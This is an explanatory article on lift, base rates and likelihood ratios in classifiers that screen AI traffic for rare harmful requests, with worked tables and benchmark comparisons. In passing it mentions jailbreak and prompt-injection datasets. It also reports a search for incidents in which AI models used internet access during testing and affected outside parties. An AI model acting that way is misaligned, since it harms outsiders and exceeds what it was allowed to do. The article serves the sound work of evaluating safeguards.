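# Lift and base rates in screening for rare harmful AI requests

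## What is lift, and how rare are the requests that AI screening looks for?

Lift is how many times more common harmful requests are among those a classifier flags than in AI traffic as a whole. If one request in 10,000 is harmful overall, and one in 100 flagged requests is harmful, the lift is 100.

Companies that run large AI models screen much of their traffic automatically. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scores each request or exchange, and a score above a set threshold triggers an action that differs from system to system. When a query to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggers a safeguard, a less capable model answers instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal work and pages a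 person, who can halt the job.

False alarms hinder legitimate users in all of these arrangements. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 because it thought misuse in that field could be catastrophic, even though it knew this would push many legitimate biologists onto the weaker model. Whether screening is worth the false alarms depends partly on how many of the flagged requests are harmful, which is hard to know in advance. Developers usually compare classifiers on test sets with many harmful examples, but in real traffic only one request in ten thousand, or fewer, may be harmful.

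### A worked case

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the benign ones. It therefore raises 900 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. There are many false alarms despite the low rate because 9,999,000 of the requests are benign. The standard measures can all be calculated from these counts.

| Term | Meaning | In this case |
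|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate (π) | Fraction of all requests that are harmful | 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | Fraction of harmful requests that the classifier flags | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Fraction of benign requests that the classifier flags | 9,999 / 9,999,000 = 0.1% |
| Share flagged (d) | Fraction of all requests that the classifier flags | 10,899 / 10,000,000 = 0.109% |
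| Precision | Fraction of flagged requests that are harmful | 900 / 10,899 = 8.3% |
| Lift | Precision divided by prevalence | 826 |
| Likelihood ratio (LR) | Recall divided by false positive rate | 900 |

Lift has a second formula, which is often handier. Precision equals π·TPR/d, so dividing it by π leaves TPR/d, recall over the share flagged. Here 90% divided by 0.109% again gives 826. Written out in full:

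lift = TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A reviewer who reads all 10,899 flagged requests finds 900 harmful ones, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. Still, eleven of every twelve flagged requests are benign. When the base rate is low, a screen can have both high lift and low precision, so either number alone can be misleading.

Lift cannot exceed 1/π, because precision cannot exceed 100%. That limit is 10,000 here but only 2 on a test set that is half harmful. Lift also cannot exceed 1/d, because recall cannot exceed 100%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. If the figure were exactly 5%, lift could be at most 20, however good the classifier and however rare the misuse. Lift approaches the likelihood ratio as harmful requests become rarer.

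Other fields have their own names for the same quantities. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (Powers, 2015) uses "sensitivity" for recall, "fallout" for the false positive rate and, confusingly, "bias" for the share flagged.

### From mailing lists to ranked scores

Lift comes from direct marketing. A firm with a million customers may lose money by writing to all of them, so it ranks them by their predicted chance of responding and writes only to those at the top. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand (1999), in *Estimating Campaign Benefits and Modeling Lift*, define lift as the frequency of targets in the chosen subset divided by their frequency in the whole population, which is the ratio in the table above. One of their lists has 150,616 records and 2,046 targets, a base rate of 1.36%. The top 5% of the ranked list contained 448 targets, or 5.95% of the records in that group, for a lift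 of 4.38. Lift fell to 3.46 in the top 10%, and it is always 1 over a whole list.

These base rates are high by the standards of AI screening. Across the 26 marketing problems that Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand tabulate, the target rate T runs from about 1% to 22%. They measured lift with the share flagged set equal to T and got values between about 2 and 12. From these results they drew the rule of thumb that a good model's lift at that cutoff is usually within 20% of √(1/T). They were suspicious of much higher values, which often came from a data field that gave away the answer. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the rule would give a lift of 100, but their data include no base rate near that low, so there is little reason to trust that figure.

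Every cut through a ranked list corresponds to a score threshold, and moving the cut down the list traces the curves that people use to compare classifiers. *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications* (Shmueli, 2019) gives a small example with 24 scored records, 12 of them positive, which here stand for harmful requests. The seven highest-scoring records are all harmful, the eighth is benign, and benign records become more common further down the list.

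| Records flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Share flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 7 | 58.3% | 0% | 29.2% | 2.00 |
| Top 8 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 1.75 |
| Top 12 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 1.67 |
| Top 16 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.50 |
| All 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every cut. Each harmful record moves the curve one step up, and each benign record moves it one step to the right. The lift curve plots lift against the share of records flagged.

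Both curves come from the same ordering, but a lift chart depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. The ROC curve does not, as Vuk and Curk (2006) point out in *ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot*, because recall and the false positive rate are each fractions of a single class. Readers should check the vertical axis of published charts. Vuk and Curk's "lift chart" shows the number of true positives, not the lift ratio, and Shmueli complains that papers and even software packages use "gains" and "lift" interchangeably.

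Lift is unrelated to "uplift", AI developers' word for the help that a model gives an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors. That claim is about the models' usefulness for doing harm, not about a classifier.

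### Published rates

Some of the most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They cover users in distress rather than misuse of the model. OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users and messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, of psychosis or mania, and of heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It called the analysis initial and warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly. The percentages are tiny, but ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025).

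OpenAI makes a medical comparison in a footnote. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one in 10,000 messages contains possible signs of psychosis or mania. The worked example uses the same base rate, and false alarms outnumber true ones there by eleven to one.

Newer figures are in a similar range. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for "reality distortion" in roughly one conversation in 1,300. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI's figure is the rate of bad answers rather than bad requests, before any other safeguard acts.

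| What the developer counted | Unit | Rate | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | Weekly user | 0.15% | 670 |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | Message | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly user | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Message | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly user | 0.15% | 670 |
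| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Message | 0.03% | 3,300 |
| Severe reality-distortion potential (Anthropic) | Conversation | 0.08% | 1,300 |
| Answers that violate the harassment policy (OpenAI) | Conversation turn | 0.0086% | 11,600 |

There is some reason to doubt the harassment figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published less than three months earlier, gave a corresponding estimate of 0.056%, more than six times as high. The drop is probably an artefact of a change OpenAI made to its measuring pipeline between the two estimates. OpenAI says the old and new estimates are not comparable, and it found no significant difference on harassment when it ran both models through the new pipeline.

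Rates of deliberate misuse are harder to find, because developers mostly publish counts. Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, including 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown material. It does not publish total traffic, so readers can't convert these counts into rates. A threat-intelligence report from Anthropic (2026) describes individual cases.

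The closest thing to a measured rate comes from an eleven-month period when Anthropic mistakenly did not run its bioweapon classifiers on traffic from its outside contractors, about 133 million exchanges. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human turn from that period, and The Next Web reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. These figures don't give an exact rate, because a transcript can hold many exchanges and contractors are not the general public. Still, unless the search missed a great deal, one in 10,000 looks far too high for misuse this grave, at least among contractors.

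Some targets are even rarer. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million internal transcripts for incidents in which a model had used internet access during testing and affected outside parties. The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and the search found the four known incidents again. These targets are actions by AI systems rather than requests from users, but lift is calculated the same way. If the first stage caught every incident, its lift was 1/0.019, or about 52. That still left only one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, too many to handle without a second, automated check.

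### What counts as one item

OpenAI's rates depend heavily on whether it counts users or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message, because one such message among dozens of ordinary ones is enough to count the user. For suicidal thinking, the user rate is three times the message rate, but only the message rate includes implicit signs. The gap would presumably be wider if both rates used the same definition.

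Changing the unit changes the error rates as well as the base rate, and can change lift greatly. If 100,000 users each send 50 messages in a week (an invented number), then at OpenAI's rates for psychosis or mania, 500 of the 5 million messages show possible signs, and they come from 70 users, about seven messages each. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 450 of those messages and about 5,000 others. The lift is 826, as before.

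With the same classifier, threshold and traffic, the lift falls to 20 if we count users instead of messages and flag anyone with at least one flagged message. Nearly all of the 70 users we are looking for are flagged, because the classifier has about seven chances to catch each one. But each of the other 99,930 users has 50 chances to set off a false alarm, and if the alarms are independent, 4.9% of these users do. That brings the total to about 4,950 flagged users.

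In reality the alarms are not independent. A novelist writing about a breakdown may trigger the classifier every evening, so many false alarms can come from one user, and the user-level lift would probably be higher than 20. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that 37.4% of flagged user turns were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn. Among jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules, 6,403 flags came from 2,199 distinct texts. Counting distinct texts could therefore give quite a different prevalence from counting turns.

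The share of turns flagged also depends on the detector. In the same study, a word list flagged 2.12% of user turns and a moderation system flagged 3.65%, but the moderation system flagged only 38.6% of the turns that the word list did. The word list caught coercive commands that contained nothing toxic, while the moderation system caught toxic content that was often not aimed at the assistant.

The measured rate also depends on the length of the counting period. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to estimate the number of monthly conversations. It notes that one user may have several such conversations and that a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted more than once. Comparing lift across developers requires a common unit, and there currently isn't one. Anthropic reports figures by session,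 conversation and transcript, while OpenAI uses users, messages and turns.

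## How does lift change when the base rate falls and the threshold stays fixed?

As harmful requests become rarer, lift rises but never exceeds the classifier's likelihood ratio, and precision falls towards zero. Both results assume a pure prevalence shift, in which the proportion of harmful requests changes but the kinds of requests within the harmful and benign groups do not. Recall and the false positive rate therefore stay the same.

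The assumption often fails. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set one jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5% of curated benign prompts. At that threshold, it flagged 23.6% of benign prompts from real users. For now, though, we assume that only π changes.

### The formula

The full expression for lift, TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR), becomes simpler if we divide top and bottom by TPR. That leaves FPR/TPR in the denominator, which is 1/LR:

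lift = 1 / (π + (1 − π)/LR)

At a fixed threshold, lift depends only on the base rate and the likelihood ratio (LR). The classifier from the worked case flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of benign ones, so its LR is 900. A classifier that flags 45% and 0.05% has the same LR, and therefore the same lift at every base rate, although it misses far more harmful requests.

| Base rate (π) | Ceiling on lift (1/π) | Lift | Precision |
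|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.998 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 9.90 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 90.1 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 474 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 826 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 892 | 0.89% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 899 | 0.09% |

The denominator also equals 1/LR + π(1 − 1/LR). If LR is above 1, this falls steadily towards 1/LR as π goes to zero, so lift rises towards LR without reaching it. Precision is π times lift, so it stays below π·LR and goes to zero as π does. Williams (2021) derives the same limit for precision in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*. The only exception is a classifier with no false positives.

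The two parts of the original denominator are equal when π = 1/(LR + 1), or one in 901 here. At that base rate, half of the flagged requests are harmful, and lift is about half of LR. Lift depends mostly on the classifier when harm is much rarer than that, and mostly on the base rate when harm is much more common, in which case a better classifier can hardly improve it. When the base rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the lift in the table rises by only 73 while precision falls from 8.3% to 0.09%, so a rising lift doesn't mean that reviewers' work is getting easier.

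A classifier that flags at random has an LR of 1, and its lift is 1 at every base rate. Lift exceeds 1, meaning precision is higher than prevalence, exactly when recall is higher than the false positive rate. *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* (2016) proposes this condition as the minimum for a useful classifier. A classifier that meets it at one base rate meets it at all of them.

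Williams also tried the conversion on simulated data. Williams trained a simple classifier, measured its precision at each level of recall on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and used the results to predict precision with one positive for every ten negatives. The predictions agreed well with a second test on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives, as expected, because the simulation was designed to change only the prevalence.

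### Why two classifiers never change places

Suppose classifier A has a higher likelihood ratio than classifier B, each at its own fixed threshold. Then (1 − π)/LR is smaller for A than for B at every base rate π between 0 and 1. Adding π to both gives the denominators of their lifts, so A has the smaller denominator and the higher lift at every such base rate. If the likelihood ratios are equal, so are the lifts. The proof also covers two thresholds of the same classifier.

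The odds that a flagged request is harmful are the odds before flagging, π/(1 − π), multiplied by LR. Two classifiers on the same traffic start from the same odds, so a request flagged by the one with the higher LR is more likely to be harmful.

Plant scientists use this to compare tests that predict which crops will need treatment for disease. *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* (Hughes, Reed and McRoberts, 2020) compares a test that has a recall of 83.3% and an LR of 5.3 with a stricter one that has a recall of 39% and an LR of 39. If 5% of crops need treatment, the lifts are 4.4 and 13.4. The stricter test also has the higher lift at any other base rate, but it misses most of the crops that need treatment, so its higher lift doesn't settle whether a farmer should prefer it.

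All of this depends on the thresholds staying fixed. A service that always flags the same share of its traffic has to move its thresholds when the base rate changes, which can change the order.

### Why a balanced test set hides the difference

As the base rate falls, two classifiers keep the same order by lift, but the gap between them widens. On a test set that is half harmful, likelihood ratios of 100 and 1,000 give almost the same lift.

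| Base rate | Lift if LR = 100 | Lift if LR = 1,000 | Second lift ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.980 | 1.998 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 9.17 | 9.91 | 1.08 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 91.0 | 1.81 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 500 | 5.50 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 909 | 9.18 |

When one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer using the first classifier reads about 101 flagged requests for each harmful one, compared with 11 for the second, even though most people would call the two classifiers tied in the first row.

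The same crowding appears in real diagnostic tests. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* reports likelihood ratios of 27, 159, 196 and 217 for four tests for glanders, a disease of horses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, their lifts are 26, 138, 164 and 178. At 3%, their lifts are 15.1, 27.7, 28.6 and 29.0, and the maximum possible is 33.3. In the study's sample, where 7.9% of the animals were infected, the best two tests would have lifts of 11.9 and 12.0.

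Test sets for AI safeguards usually have base rates much further from deployment than that. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a filter for harmful prompts on 2,568 harmful prompts and 2,000 benign ones, so lift cannot exceed 1.78. Its developers balanced the data to keep a lopsided mix from making accuracy misleading. That is sensible if accuracy is the measure, since a classifier that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate when one request in 10,000 is harmful, but it leaves little room for lift to vary.

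*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists the share of malicious prompts in some common AI security datasets. The most balanced is 49.7% malicious, so the maximum lift is 2.01. WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts, is 90.5% malicious, which limits lift to 1.10. BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in emails, code and tables, is 95.3% malicious, which limits lift to 1.05. Several others, including AdvBench and HarmBench, contain only malicious prompts. Every classifier that flags anything has a lift of exactly 1 on those datasets, so they are useful for measuring recall but not lift.

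### A guardrail test on 970 prompts

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to screen prompts sent to a small language model. They took 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, and 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a dataset for finding filters that refuse too much. Of the 970 prompts, 720 (74.2%) were harmful, so blocking every prompt would give a lift of 1, and the highest possible lift is 970/720, or 1.347.

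We can use the counts to compare two thresholds. One version of the guardrail blocks any prompt that Jev rates at least 50% likely to be harmful. The other blocks a prompt outright only if Jev rates it at least 90% likely to be harmful, and it handles doubtful cases by also checking the model's answer. The table doesn't include that second check.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts blocked | Benign prompts blocked | LR | Lift in the test | Lift at one in 10,000 |
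|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 698 of 720 | 24 of 250 | 10.1 | 1.302 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 661 of 720 | 1 of 250 | 230 | 1.345 | 224 |

In the test, the stricter threshold raises precision from 96.7% to 99.8%, which improves lift by about 3%. If each threshold kept the same error rates when only one request in 10,000 was harmful, the stricter one would improve lift more than twentyfold. About one in 990 blocked prompts would be harmful at the looser threshold, compared with one in 45 at the stricter one.

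The LR of 230 is uncertain because it depends on a single blocked benign prompt, and a second would have halved it. The safe prompts are also hard negatives, meaning benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. One asks how best to choke an opponent in judo. Ordinary traffic contains fewer questions like that, so the real false positive rate could be much lower at both thresholds. Cognetti and Krishnamachari caution that the benchmarks may not resemble production traffic.

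### Carrying a test lift to deployment

A reader who knows only the lift and the base rate of a test can recover the likelihood ratio by solving the formula for it:

LR = (1 − π) / (1/lift − π)

Putting this LR and the deployment base rate into the original formula gives the expected lift in deployment. For example, a lift of 9.17 on a test set that is 10% harmful implies an LR of about 100, and so a lift of about 99 when one in 10,000 requests is harmful. *Reply to the comment made by Šicho, Vorśilák and Svozil* (De Winter and Lopes, 2018) gives an equivalent formula that starts from precision, in which the LR is the odds of harm among flagged items divided by the odds among all items.

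Interpreting a lift requires knowing the base rate. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013) gives an example of two results with the same lift of 1.95 but ceilings of 2 and 10. If those ceilings come from base rates of 50% and 10%, the first result implies a likelihood ratio of 39 and the second a likelihood ratio of 2.2.

Rounding the lift can ruin the calculation of LR. On a balanced test set, a reported lift of 1.98 could be anything from 1.975 to 1.985, which puts LR between 79 and 132, a range that is still usable. But a lift of 1.998 rounds to 2.00, from which a reader can infer only that LR is at least 399. Taken literally, the rounded figure makes the denominator zero and LR infinite. Reporting the third decimal place still leaves a range from 799 to 1,332. If the test set were 1% harmful, the same classifier's lift would round to 91, which would put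 LR between 943 and 1,066.

A small relative error in lift becomes a relative error in the likelihood ratio (LR) that is 1/(1 − precision) times as large. For a classifier with an LR of 1,000 on a balanced test set, precision is 99.9% and the multiplier is about 1,000, so a 0.01% error in lift becomes a 10% error in LR. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the multiplier is only 1.1. Estimating LR from lift is therefore much less reliable when precision is high, and developers mostly publish results from test sets where it is high.

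Starting from counts, or from recall and the false positive rate, instead of lift avoids this problem. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) gives a correction that multiplies the true positives by the real base rate over the test base rate, and the false positives by the real benign share over the test benign share. For Jev at the looser threshold and a real base rate of one in 10,000, the 698 true positives become 0.094 and the 24 false positives become 93. Precision is then 0.1%, and lift is 10.1, as in the table.

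Brabec and Machlica want test sets to resemble real data as closely as possible, ideally with no resampling. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) argues that matching the real base rate is unnecessary and often a poor choice. Under a pure prevalence shift, the 2020 paper is clearly right. A test set of 10,000 prompts that matched a base rate of one in 10,000 would contain one harmful prompt, too few to measure recall.

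### One detector on three pools

Developers rarely publish results for one classifier at one threshold on several datasets with different base rates, but a study of financial data comes close. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) examined a detector that scans stock-index futures for sudden price moves, which are supposed to mark official economic announcements. They could check every detection against the official dates and times. The detector ran on three pools of candidate dates: the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, the first Friday of each month (when jobs figures usually come out), and the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month (when inflation figures do).

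| Pool | Candidates | Base rate | Detections | True detections | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve calendar | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First Fridays | 200 | 0.82 | 122 | 111 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Business days 6–16 | 1,569 | 0.105 | 596 | 109 | 0.183 | 1.74 |

Precision falls sharply while lift rises, as expected from the formula. Averaging the precision from the first two pools gives a prediction of 95.5% for the third, but its actual precision was 18.3%. Huang and colleagues predicted 17.7% using the third pool's own base rate and recall, and a false positive rate worked out from theory.

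Because of a bug, the detector compared two-minute price moves with one-second volatility without scaling between them, so in theory it fires on 36% of ordinary windows. Testing on the Federal Reserve calendar could not have exposed the bug, because every candidate there was a real announcement and false alarms were impossible. Even in the third pool, the detector's likelihood ratio was only about 1.9, so a lift of 1.74 was already close to the limit.

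Recall also changed, from 90% in the first pool to 68% and 66% in the others, so this was not quite a pure prevalence shift. Combining the first pool's recall with the theoretical false positive rate would give a lift of 2.2 in the third pool, about a quarter too high.

Huang and colleagues then removed this complication by using simulated prices, with a real jump in 2% of the windows. They compared the faulty detector with a properly scaled one that was nominally about as strict. Precision was 5.3% for the first and 88.2% for the second, so the lifts were 2.65 and 44.1, out of a maximum possible 50. Inverting the formula gives likelihood ratios of about 2.7 and 366. The second detector's lift is nearly 17 times the first's here, but on a balanced test set it would be only 36% higher (1.99 against 1.47).

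### Measures without the ceiling

Researchers in other fields have run into the same ceiling and proposed ways to avoid it. One is precision gain, which Flach and Kull's *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* defines as (precision − π) / ((1 − π) · precision). It is 0 when precision equals the base rate and 1 when precision is perfect. Williams showed that it simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR, or 1 − 1/LR, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. At fixed thresholds, precision gain therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as lift. But at any base rate it gives good classifiers nearly equal scores, such as 0.99 for an LR of 100 and 0.999 for an LR of 1,000. The area under a precision-gain curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, doesn't help either. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) describes that area as "hardly usable" when positives are very rare.

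Drug researchers use software to rank large libraries of molecules by how likely each is to bind to a target protein, and they call lift the enrichment factor. DUD-E, a standard benchmark, has on average 61 decoys for each binder, so the enrichment factor on it can't exceed about 62. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, estimate that software needs an enrichment factor of around 1,000 to match laboratory screening, which is far higher than DUD-E can measure.

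Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues (2017), in *The power metric*, proposed TPR/(TPR + FPR) as a replacement. This equals the precision a classifier would have on a balanced test set, which is half its lift there. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but good classifiers' scores still crowd together near the maximum. In simulations with 100 binders among 10,000 molecules, selecting the top 0.5%, the power metric rose from 0.95 for a good model to 0.98 for a better one, while the likelihood ratio rose from 22 to 50. Lopes and colleagues value the power metric partly because it varied much less from one simulated run to the next. For telling good classifiers apart when harm is rare, the likelihood ratio seems the better choice, even though it is noisier.

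Brocidiacono and colleagues used the second formula for lift, recall divided by the share flagged, but estimated the two parts on separate sets of molecules. Their "Bayes enrichment factor" is the fraction of known binders that score above a cutoff, divided by the fraction of random molecules that do. Its ceiling is one divided by the share selected, regardless of how many binders the benchmark contains. When they reanalysed earlier results on DUD-E, one model's median enrichment in the top 1% was 21 by the old measure and 23 by the new one. In the top 0.1%, it was 42 by the old measure and 77 by the new one, which is above the old measure's ceiling.

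The same method would work for AI requests. A developer could measure recall on a collection of known harmful prompts, measure the share flagged in a random sample of real traffic, and divide recall by that share. The result would be an estimate of lift at the real base rate, and the developer wouldn't need to know that base rate or label the random sample. The known harmful prompts would still have to resemble those that real users send.

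## Can the best classifier change when a fixed share of traffic is flagged?

The best classifier can change if the classifiers' ROC curves cross. A service that always flags the same share of its traffic has to lower its thresholds as harmful requests become rarer, and the classifier that is best at a strict threshold may not be best at a looser one. This can't happen with fixed thresholds, because each classifier's likelihood ratio stays the same.

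A fixed share makes sense when the capacity to act is limited. A review team can read only so many requests a day, and a company might divert at most 1% of requests to a weaker model. The service then ranks requests by score and acts on the highest-scoring ones. We still assume a pure prevalence shift, so the ROC curves do not change.

### How the threshold moves

Suppose a service flags the top 1% of 10 million requests, or 100,000. If a million of the requests are harmful, nearly all the requests a good classifier flags can be harmful, and the threshold is very high. If only 1,000 are harmful, at least 99,000 of the flagged requests must be benign, and the threshold has to be low enough to include them. The false positive rate rises from almost zero to about 1% with the same classifier.

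On a ROC plot, all the points that flag a share d lie on a straight line:

π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR = d

The service operates where this line meets the classifier's ROC curve. Flach, in *ROC analysis and evaluation metrics for machine learning*, draws the line for base rates at, above and below 50%. At 50% it slopes down at 45 degrees, and it gets steeper as the base rate falls. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the same line in counts. If a workforce can handle K cases, recall times the number of positives, plus the false positive rate times the number of negatives, must equal K. Dividing by the total number of cases gives the equation above.

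For a given d, the lines for all base rates pass through the point where recall and the false positive rate both equal d, which is where a classifier that flags at random would operate. As π falls, the line pivots around that point until it is vertical at FPR = d. A ROC curve above the diagonal meets the line to the left of the pivot, so the meeting point slides right and up along the curve. Solving for the false positive rate shows how far it still has to go:

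FPR = d − π·(TPR − d)/(1 − π)

When the harmful share of requests, π, is below the flagged share, d, the false positive rate differs from d by less than π. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the service flags 1%, its false positive rate is between 0.99% and 1%.

When every classifier flags the same share of traffic, d, lift is recall divided by d, so ranking classifiers by lift is the same as ranking them by recall at the cut. Once the base rate π is far below d, the false positive rate at the cut is close to d, so this is practically the ranking by recall at FPR = d. As π falls further, the ranking can change only if two ROC curves cross in the narrow range between their false positive rates at the cut and d.

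Flagging a fixed share of traffic makes classifiers easier to compare in one respect, because when two classifiers flag the same number of requests, the one that catches more harmful requests also raises fewer false alarms.

### Two classifiers that change places

In an invented example, classifier A behaves like a list of known attacks, catching half of the harmful requests with hardly any false alarms but finding few of the rest. Classifier B is worse than A at the very top of its ranking but much better a little further down.

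| False positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 55% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 50% |
| 1% | 65% | 85% |
| 10% | 75% | 97% |

Straight lines join these points to each other and to the corners of the plot, (0, 0) and (1, 1). To find A's lift at a base rate of 1%, we find the point on its curve where A flags exactly 1% of traffic. A flags 0.70% of traffic at the 0.1% false positive rate and 1.64% at the 1% rate, so the point is between them. Between these rates, recall is 0.60 + 5.56 × (FPR − 0.001). Substituting this into the equation for the line where 1% of traffic is flagged gives a false positive rate of 0.39% and a recall of 61.6%, so the lift is 61.6.

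The next table repeats this for four base rates. The counts are for 10 million requests, of which the service flags 100,000.

| Base rate | Lift of A | Lift of B | Harmful requests A catches | Harmful requests B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 99,982 | 99,910 |
| 1% | 61.6 | 61.3 | 61,599 | 61,309 |
| 0.1% | 64.6 | 81.9 | 6,465 | 8,185 |
| 0.01% | 65.0 | 84.7 | 650 | 847 |

At a base rate of 10%, both classifiers fill almost the whole quota with harmful requests, so a test at that rate would show them as equal. At 1%, A is very slightly ahead. At one in 10,000, B's lift is 30% higher than A's, and both lifts are close to their limits of 65 for A and 85 for B. Each limit is the classifier's recall at a 1% false positive rate, divided by 1%.

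The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 61.7%. The classifiers tie when the line for the flagged share runs through that crossing. If the crossing is at false positive rate f and recall t, the base rate at which they tie is

π = (d − f) / (t − f)

Here that is 0.006/0.613, or 0.98%. A has the higher lift when more than about one request in 102 is harmful, and B does when harmful requests are rarer than that. If two classifiers' curves cross several times, the one with the higher lift can change several times.

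The formula gives a possible base rate only if d is between f and t. If the service flagged less than 0.4% of its traffic, A would be ahead at every base rate, because the cut would never reach the crossing.

When the flagged share is fixed, the likelihood ratio changes with the base rate, which it does not do at a fixed threshold. Classifier A's likelihood ratio drops from 50,000 at a base rate of 10% to 65.4 at a base rate of one in 10,000, while its lift rises from 10 to 65.0. As the base rate falls, the two converge on recall divided by the flagged share, d.

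At a false positive rate of 1%, recall is 65% for A and 85% for B. A developer could have measured B's advantage on any test set with enough benign examples, whatever its base rate. Someone who plans to flag 1% of real traffic should compare the classifiers by this recall, not by their lift in the top 1% of a test set where harm is common.

Provost and Fawcett point out that when the number of flagged cases is fixed, rather than the share, changing only the size of the pool may change which classifier is preferable. Suppose reviewers can still read 100,000 requests but traffic grows to 50 million, with one in 10,000 harmful as before. They now read only 0.2% of traffic. A finds 3,026 of the 5,000 harmful requests and B finds 2,684, so A is the better choice again even though the base rate hasn't changed.

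### How often do ROC curves cross?

Crossings arise naturally when classifiers are good at different things. Provost and Fawcett imagine two systems that rank 100 cases, half of them positive. The first detects a feature found in 20 of the positives and none of the negatives, and ranks those 20 cases at the top. The second detects a feature found in 20 of the negatives and none of the positives, and ranks those 20 at the bottom. Both rank the remaining cases at random. The first system is better for selecting fewer than 50 cases, and the second is better for selecting more.

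They vary only the number selected, but a change in the base rate can also reverse which of the two classifiers is better. The classifiers' curves cross at a false positive rate of 37.5% and a recall of 62.5%. If a service always selects the top 45%, the classifier that recognises positives is better when more than 30% of cases are positive. Below 30%, the one that recognises negatives is better, because ruling out obvious negatives helps more when nearly all cases are negative.

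Provost and Fawcett looked at two earlier studies to see how often ROC curves cross in real data. Andrew Bradley had compared six learning algorithms on six medical data sets, and no classifier had the best curve throughout on any of them. In their own study with Ron Kohavi, one classifier was best throughout on only one of ten data sets. On another of the ten, Satimage, the outer boundary of the curves had seven stretches, divided among four classifiers.

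This is decent evidence that crossings are normal, but it doesn't show how often they matter for AI safeguards. These were small problems from the 1990s, and some of the curves were very close, so some of the crossings could be due to chance. A crossing also matters only if it occurs at a false positive rate below the flagged share, so one at 20% is irrelevant to a service that flags 1% of traffic.

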